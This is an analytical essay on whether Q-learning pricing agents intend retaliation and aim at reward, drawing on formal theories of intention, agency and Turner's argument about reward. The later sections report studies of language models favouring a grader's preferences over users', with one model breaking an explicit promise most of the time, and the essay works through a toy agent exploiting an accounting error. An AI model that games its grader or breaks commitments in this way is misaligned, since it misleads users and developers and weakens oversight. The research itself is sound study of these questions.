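The calculations here apply both definitions to pricing agents, which neither paper discusses. Both definitions refer to the agent's beliefs about what its actions cause. A pricing table contains no such beliefs, so the calculations must use the true profits and the rival's true rule instead.

After a cut, a win-stay, lose-shift agent charges the low price, which is worth 6.6354. After two high prices, it charges the high price, which is worth 6.7500. The table below gives the value of the price it does not charge in each case, with different outcomes guaranteed.

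| Last prices | Alternative price | Outcome guaranteed anyway | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | high | none | 6.4216 |
| CD | high | rival's high price next period | 6.5305 |
| CD | high | this period's profit from the low price | 6.5265 |
| CD | high | both of these | 6.6354 |
| CC | low | none | 6.6715 |
| CC | low | rival's high price next period | 6.7804 |

After a cut, retaliating would still be better for the agent than charging the high price even if the rival were guaranteed to return to the high price, so the rival's return is not the agent's whole reason to retaliate. Retaliating would also still be better if only the present profit were guaranteed. If both were guaranteed, the two prices would be equally good, because nothing else distinguishes them. The rival's return therefore counts as intended, together with the present profit, much as Louis intended both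 deaths.

Under grim trigger, the low price's whole advantage over other prices is the profit it earns in the current period. Guaranteeing that profit is enough by itself for the agent to choose the low price, so its retaliation is not intended to affect the rival.

Restraint more easily counts as instrumental than retaliation does. If the rival were certain to price high next period, undercutting would be worth 6.7804, more than the 6.7500 from keeping the price high. The agent keeps its price high because of how the rival would respond to a cut.

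These figures assume that the agent prices high in the following period. If it followed its own table, it would charge the low price again, and the guaranteed high price from the rival would bring the alternatives only to 6.4560 after a cut and 6.7059 after two high prices. Restraint and retaliation would then each pass only if the guaranteed set also included the agent's own high price next period. In both cases the rival's high price belongs to the smallest set that works, so the conclusion about it does not change.

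Deterrence does not count as intended under either definition as long as the rival's rule is fixed. A win-stay, lose-shift rival never chooses to undercut after two high prices, whatever the agent would do in response. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy it might follow. If the rival were modeled as learning from the agent's conduct, deterrence could count as intended, but the agent would need beliefs about how its rival learns.

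### Whether the system would change its conduct

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that does not depend on beliefs. One fixes an outcome in the real environment, and if the system then changes its policy, it intended that outcome. They prove that this version agrees with their main definition if the system always finds the best policy and switches only when it gains by doing so.

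If a learner's rival always returned to the high price next period, whatever the learner charged, the learner would discover with enough exploration that it should undercut. By this version, then, its earlier restraint was intended to keep the rival's price high. But the learner would still retaliate when the rival cut its price, even though the rival was certain to return to the high price, because the low price earns more in the present. If the experimenter also fixed the present profit, both prices would be equally good, and the learner would settle on one by chance.

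A frozen table would charge the same prices in all these cases, so by this version it intends nothing, not even profit. Freezing alone does not ensure this, because a fixed policy can still respond to a change that appears in its input. Ward and colleagues describe a trained video-game agent that usually ran to the end of the level but went for a coin placed directly in front of it, where it could see the coin. A pricing agent's input is last period's prices, which cannot show that its rival's next price is guaranteed.

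*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse choosing between left and right on slippery ice, with cheese probably on the right. If the ice usually made it slip the opposite way, a mouse that had learned this would set off to the left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

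We can replace the pricing agent's win-stay, lose-shift rival with one that plays tit-for-tat, which returns to the high price by itself after a cut and answers a low price with another low price. Retaliating is now worth 6.57, while charging the high price is worth 6.75. Watkins and Dayan's proof implies that a learner that met its conditions would learn not to retaliate against this fixed rival. The learner therefore counts as an agent, but the frozen table does not, because it would still retaliate.

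Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning in general. They treat the training process as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This agrees with the view that retaliation gets its purpose from its history.

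Their method can also show whether an outcome matters to a system only as a means. If the rival's price no longer affected the agent's sales, a retrained learner would earn the same whatever the rival did, and its prices would no longer depend on the rival's rule. So the rival's response influences the learner only through profit. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "instrumental", though it applies to the learner and not to the table.

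This test provides limited evidence about the original experiments because it has to replace the rival with a fixed rule, whereas during training both agents were learning. A learner could adapt well to fixed rivals and still have reached high prices because its learning and its rival's affected each other. Kenton and colleagues also guarantee correct results only if every agent plays a best reply in every situation and after every change, which trained pricing pairs rarely do.

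### Intentions assigned from outside

An obvious objection to these definitions is that the modeller, not the agent, supplies the intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the result depends on the choice of variables. In one example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five other people. The bystander intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Likewise, if the modeller of retaliation leaves present profit out of the list of outcomes, no set containing the rival's return makes the high price as good as the low one, so the agent no longer intends the return.

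*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues on similar grounds. Their procedure finds an agent in a model with separate variables for how each part of the system works, but none in essentially the same model without them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on the frame the modeller chooses. One can reply that any causal question requires choosing a frame, and that once the variables are fixed, the answer no longer depends on the modeller's preference. The result for restraint, at least, stayed the same under a change in what the agent would do next.

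A more serious difficulty is that the belief-based calculations used the market's profits, the rival's rule and the prices the agent would charge, but nothing else stored in the agent. A table typed in by hand with the same prices would get the same results. So would the shared table in the simplest proof by Bertrand and colleagues, in which the learner never experienced a price cut by one firm alone. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that theorems for inferring beliefs and preferences from choices may attribute both to a policy that acts purely at random.

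Philosophers who follow Dennett might answer that having an intention just is behaving in a way that the intention helps to predict. But if the frozen table held its price in order to keep the rival's price high, we would expect it to start undercutting once the rival's high price was guaranteed. It would instead go on charging the high price, so attributing that intention to it leads to a wrong prediction.

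## Whether reward is what the table aims at

The formal tests of intention took discounted profit as the agent's goal and checked which effects served it. Profit is the natural candidate because it is the only reward in the update rule. But a reward can train an agent without being the agent's goal. If the table doesn't aim at profit, its retaliation may not be a means to anything.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

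The best-known argument for separating reward from what an agent aims at is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner asks readers to imagine eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see friends." Few of these thoughts are about reward, so strengthening them tends to produce someone who likes pizza and company. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward itself, because the brain would strengthen those thoughts too.

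Turner also describes a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI system puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the system to recognise the trash and put it there. Turner sees no reason for the system to press the button itself, even if it later works out that doing so would reinforce its own behaviour, because training never strengthened any thoughts about pressing it. Because "reward" suggests something desirable, Turner proposes replacing the word with "cognition-updater".

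Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that such agents need not care only about reward, just as evolution selected organisms for leaving descendants without producing organisms that care only about descendants. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

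It is unclear how much of this applies to a value table. In a note added in September 2023, Turner says the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. Q-learning is model-free but isn't a policy-gradient method. The original text also asks which "non-tabular agents" become reward optimizers, which leaves out tables. Turner has since said that the note describes what the essay analysed, and that the essay's lesson applies more broadly.

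### What the numbers in a table stand for

A policy-gradient learner adjusts how likely it is to take each action. In its simplest form, it too can use a table, with a preference for each price in each row. It turns the preferences into probabilities, samples a price from them, and measures the discounted profit that follows. If the profit is above a baseline, usually an average, the learner raises its preference for the price it picked and lowers the others. If the profit is below the baseline, it does the reverse.

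One example is the row for a rival's price cut in the two-price market, where the rival follows win-stay, lose-shift. In this example, the learner starts with equal preferences, follows the same rule in later periods, and has a learning rate of 0.1. Charging the low price yields a discounted profit of 6.6354, and charging the high price yields 6.4216. The baseline is their average, 6.5285. Profit is 0.1069 above the baseline if the learner picks the low price and 0.1069 below it if the learner picks the high price. Either choice raises the probability of the low price from 50 to 50.27 percent.

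After enough of these steps, the learner charges the low price 99 percent of the time, which means its preference for the low price is 4.6 higher than its preference for the high one. Doubling all profits would make the learner reach this gap faster, but the gap would still be 4.6. The preferences record how strongly training has pushed the learner towards each price, and they are not estimates of profit.

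The entries of a value table are estimates of future profit. They would double if profits did, and they can be wrong, since an entry of 6.6354 can be compared with the profit that actually follows. Q-learning also uses them as estimates when it updates other entries, so an error in one row spreads. Adding 1 to every entry in a row would not change the price the agent charges there, but the next update of any price that leads to that row would come out 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.14 too high. The same change to a row of preferences in a policy-gradient table would have no effect on the agent's prices, immediately or later.

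Tables of action probabilities also illustrate Turner's point about what goes along with reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training one with 512 situations and 16 actions in each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The experimenters gave the actions a second trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Actions with the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The experiment applies the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to predict how much selection will change the average level of a trait, based on how strongly the trait varies with reproductive success. The equation requires only that the two vary together, so a trait can spread without contributing to success.

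### The case that the table aims at profit

A value learner seems a much better candidate for a reward optimizer than the systems Turner had in mind. The entries in its table estimate discounted profit, it charges the price with the highest estimate, and it corrects the estimates when actual profits differ. It is hard to say what more aiming at profit would require.

The table doesn't have to understand what profit is to count as a reward optimizer, at least on Turner's definition. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward, reliably chooses the reward. Turner says explicitly that such an agent need not represent reward or search for it.

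One can apply this definition to a pricing agent by separating the profit credited to the agent from the profit the firm makes. Suppose an accounting error credits the agent with 0.50 whenever it charges the high price and its rival charges the low one, while the firm earns 0.1180 in those periods. The rival's table is frozen and follows win-stay, lose-shift, so the rival keeps its price low as long as the agent's price differs from its own.

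At first the agent still answers a cut with the low price, whose entry is 6.6354. Each random pick of the high price in that row now raises the high price's entry, which starts at 6.4216. After six picks it reaches 6.66, and the agent charges the high price there even when it isn't picking at random. The rival keeps its price low, the agent keeps being credited with 0.50, and the entry climbs towards 0.50/(1 − 0.95) = 10. With enough exploration, the agent also learns to undercut when both prices are high, because a cut leads to this situation. The firm ends up with about a third of its earlier profit.

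The learner has given up real profit for credited profit, as Turner's definition describes. Turner's essay also explains why a table might be forced to do this. In value iteration, a related method that updates the whole table at once, a large reward in a distant state raises the values of the states that lead to it, then of the states that lead to those, until the agent sets off towards the reward. Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world. If the theorems about such methods applied to people, they would eventually learn to travel there and take it.

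Turner dismisses this as unrealistic because an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. That is a good reply for robots and people, but a pricing agent can safely try all its prices, and in the standard simulations it does so many times in every row of its table. The theorems fail to apply in those simulations mainly because the rival is also learning. Once the rival is frozen, the main remaining obstacle is that exploration ends. An agent that had already stopped picking prices at random would not find the accounting error.

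### The case that its numbers are only compared

With the same accounting error, the frozen table would instead charge the low price after every cut and never collect the 0.50. As in the devaluation tests, changing the reward does not affect the prices it sets.

A frozen table also doesn't need numbers that stand for profit in order to set prices. Suppose someone replaces the highest entry in each row with 15, the next highest with 14, and so on down to 1. The table will charge the same prices as before in all 225 states, though its entries no longer estimate anything. Someone could also number the prices from 1 for the best to 15 for the worst and have the program pick the smallest number. If frozen tables aim at profit because their entries estimate it, then the original table aims at profit and the converted one does not, although they behave identically against every possible rival.

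Whether the entries are profit estimates or only ranks matters when the agent updates them. If a learner started with ranks, it would add real profits to discounted ranks and would have to rebuild its estimates. The case for profit as the target is therefore strong for the learner, which uses the entries as estimates of profit, but weak for the frozen table, where only their order matters.

There is a similar dispute about whether AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, optimizes reward. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is, and it searches through possible continuations before it moves. Critics of Turner argue that it does optimize reward, because a longer search corrects the network's errors and, in the limit, finds the move that is really most likely to win. On this view the network is a cache of results that lets the program search less far. Turner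 replies that searching with a learned estimate isn't the same as searching for reward, and that the answer depends on how much an explicit search for reward contributes to the program's choices.

Neither view gives much support for saying that the pricing table aims at reward. The table also resembles a cache, but the program has no search that could correct the table's errors. Picking the largest of 15 numbers is a search only in a thin sense, because the program looks at nothing outside the row. Only experience during learning corrects the errors, so any left when the table is frozen are never corrected.

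### When a frozen system still follows reward

Turner's critics also point out that model-free training can produce a system that itself pursues reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and it will keep pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right one. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can take its past rewards as input. If the reward moved often during training, the network can learn to change levers after a few failures, and it will then do so even with its weights frozen.

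Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) give a richer example in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They used model-free methods to train recurrent agents to find food in simulated arenas, where they had to remember food patches and survive. The agents developed memory for several features of the patches and a form of implicit planning, which the researchers could detect only with analysis tools from neuroscience.

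A pricing table could do a small part of this. Suppose the cost per unit switches between 1 and 3 during training, staying at each for a long time, and the state includes the agent's last profit as well as both prices. Since the two prices and the profit together reveal the cost, the two-price table needs eight rows instead of four. After training, the frozen table could stop retaliating as soon as a single loss showed that costs had risen, though it would still only be looking up stored values.

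The standard table can't do this because its rows do not depend on profit and its training never required it to handle a change in costs. Critics are therefore right that insensitivity to reward is not a general feature of model-free learning. But their argument applies only to systems that receive some sign of changing rewards while running, and a frozen table indexed by last period's prices receives none.

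### Another end that fits the same prices

The table's retaliation could be instrumental even if reward isn't what the table aims at, as Turner's own examples show. People who care about their dogs and not about reward still buy dog food for the dogs' sake. Turner denies that reward is their end, but buying the food is still a means to another end, the dogs' welfare.

For a pricing agent, the obvious alternative to reward as the goal is a high rival price. Changing the reward tests how well this alternative fits. Suppose an agent in the two-price market receives 1 point whenever its rival charges the high price and 0 otherwise, regardless of its own profit. Against a win-stay, lose-shift rival, with no random picks and δ = 0.95, the accurate table entries would be as follows.

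| Last prices | Reward is profit: low / high | Reward is a high rival price: low / high |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 6.6715 / 6.7500 | 19.05 / 20.00 |
| One high, one low | 6.6354 / 6.4216 | 19.00 / 18.05 |

The second agent charges the same price as the first in every row, so it too follows win-stay, lose-shift. Once both tables are frozen, no rival could tell them apart by their prices. As in Turner's red object example, profit and a high rival price are so closely correlated that training on either produces the same rule.

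The reason for retaliating depends on the reward, however. When the reward is profit, about half of the low price's advantage after the rival cuts its price comes from the current period. When the reward is the rival's price, all of that advantage comes from later periods, because the agent's own price doesn't affect its current reward. The second agent's retaliation would be purely a means of bringing the rival's price back up.

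The goal we attribute to the table also changes the result of an earlier test. When the cost per unit jumps to 3, retaliation loses money, so if the frozen table's goal is reward, its continued retaliation looks like a habit. If its goal is a high rival price, retaliating still makes sense, because the rival still returns to the high price afterwards. However, an agent with that goal would not retaliate against a rival that returns to the high price by itself and answers retaliation with ten periods of low prices, but the frozen table does.

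There is also little positive reason to think the original table has this end. Its entries came from profits, and none is set aside for the rival's price. The example shows that the retaliation could be instrumental even if profit isn't the target, but it doesn't settle which end, if any, the table has.

AI safety researchers have met the same ambiguity in language models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well, and does not give it special status. A language model has the capacity for many such motivations, and an experimenter can at least look for the one it has, whereas a row of two numbers has no further structure to examine.

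The inference also fails if purpose comes from training history, since a low price can be in the table because of its effects whether or not anything aims at reward. Turner's account of reward as a reinforcer fits this historical view. Redwood Research proposes a model in which training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, which is close to Larry Wright's formula for purpose. Redwood adds that calling the result a motivation is only a way to predict what the system will do, not a claim about a mechanism inside it.

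### If profit is the target after all

If the learner does aim at profit, its retaliation is instrumental in the sense that charging any price is a means to profit. But that is also true of an agent that always charges the low price, and even of one with no rival. It therefore does not settle the dispute, which is about whether the agent charges a low price for its effect on what the rival does next.

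An agent can aim at profit and retaliate without the effect on its rival's behavior playing any part. Against a grim trigger rival, the only advantage of retaliating is present profit. The agent is then like a shopkeeper who matches a competitor's sale to keep some customers, without trying to end the sale.

The inference works better for restraint, which gives up profit in the current period. An agent that aims at discounted profit and has accurate estimates would do this only if a price cut would lose it more later than it gained now. In the two-price market, that later loss comes from the rival's response. The argument depends on the estimates being accurate. If the entry for undercutting is low only because the agent last tried it against a rule the rival has since dropped, the agent aims at profit but fails to achieve that aim, and its high price isn't a means to anything.

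### Models that can hold beliefs about their grader

Experiments in 2026 tested directly whether some language models, which are much larger than the pricing learners, act for the sake of reward. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is stricter than Turner's. It excludes the pricing learner that falls for the accounting error, although that learner is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

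In ordinary tests, a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves like one that aims for what its developers intend, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and what users or developers prefer. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Neither set showed AI systems acting on the preferences, so the models had no examples of that behavior to imitate.

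If *f* is some feature of the model's code, such as double quotation marks, the measure is

(rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. Earlier attempts failed because the documents described only the grader's preferences, so a model could infer that users probably shared them and change its code for the users' sake. Making the two sets of preferences conflict removed this ambiguity. The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

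They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional EU law against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

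This is good evidence that some trained systems act partly on their beliefs about what will be rewarded, but it doesn't show whether they value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model could also seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, and their measure counts both motives. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

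Newer theory addresses why the effect should appear in some training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training methods. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate.

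Turner suggested in 2022 how a system might come to aim at reward. If it learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills, but both could strengthen thoughts about reward. This can't happen in a value table. Each update changes one entry in one row, so the 225 rows of a pricing table have no shared disposition for training to strengthen. Training the agent on more rivals or more markets would change the entries but wouldn't create such a disposition.

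The method of Højmark and colleagues can't be applied to a table either. They could change a language model's belief about the grader and then see whether its behaviour followed, because a model's beliefs can change without its behaviour changing. To make a pricing table "believe" that charging the high price after a cut now pays better, an experimenter can only edit the entry for that price. Raising it from 6.4216 to 6.70 makes it the highest in the row, and the agent charges the high price at once. Any table would respond this way, even one filled with random numbers, so the response is not evidence of what the table aims at. Changing the actual profits and letting the agent learn doesn't solve the problem, because that changes the reward itself and leaves no belief about reward to test.
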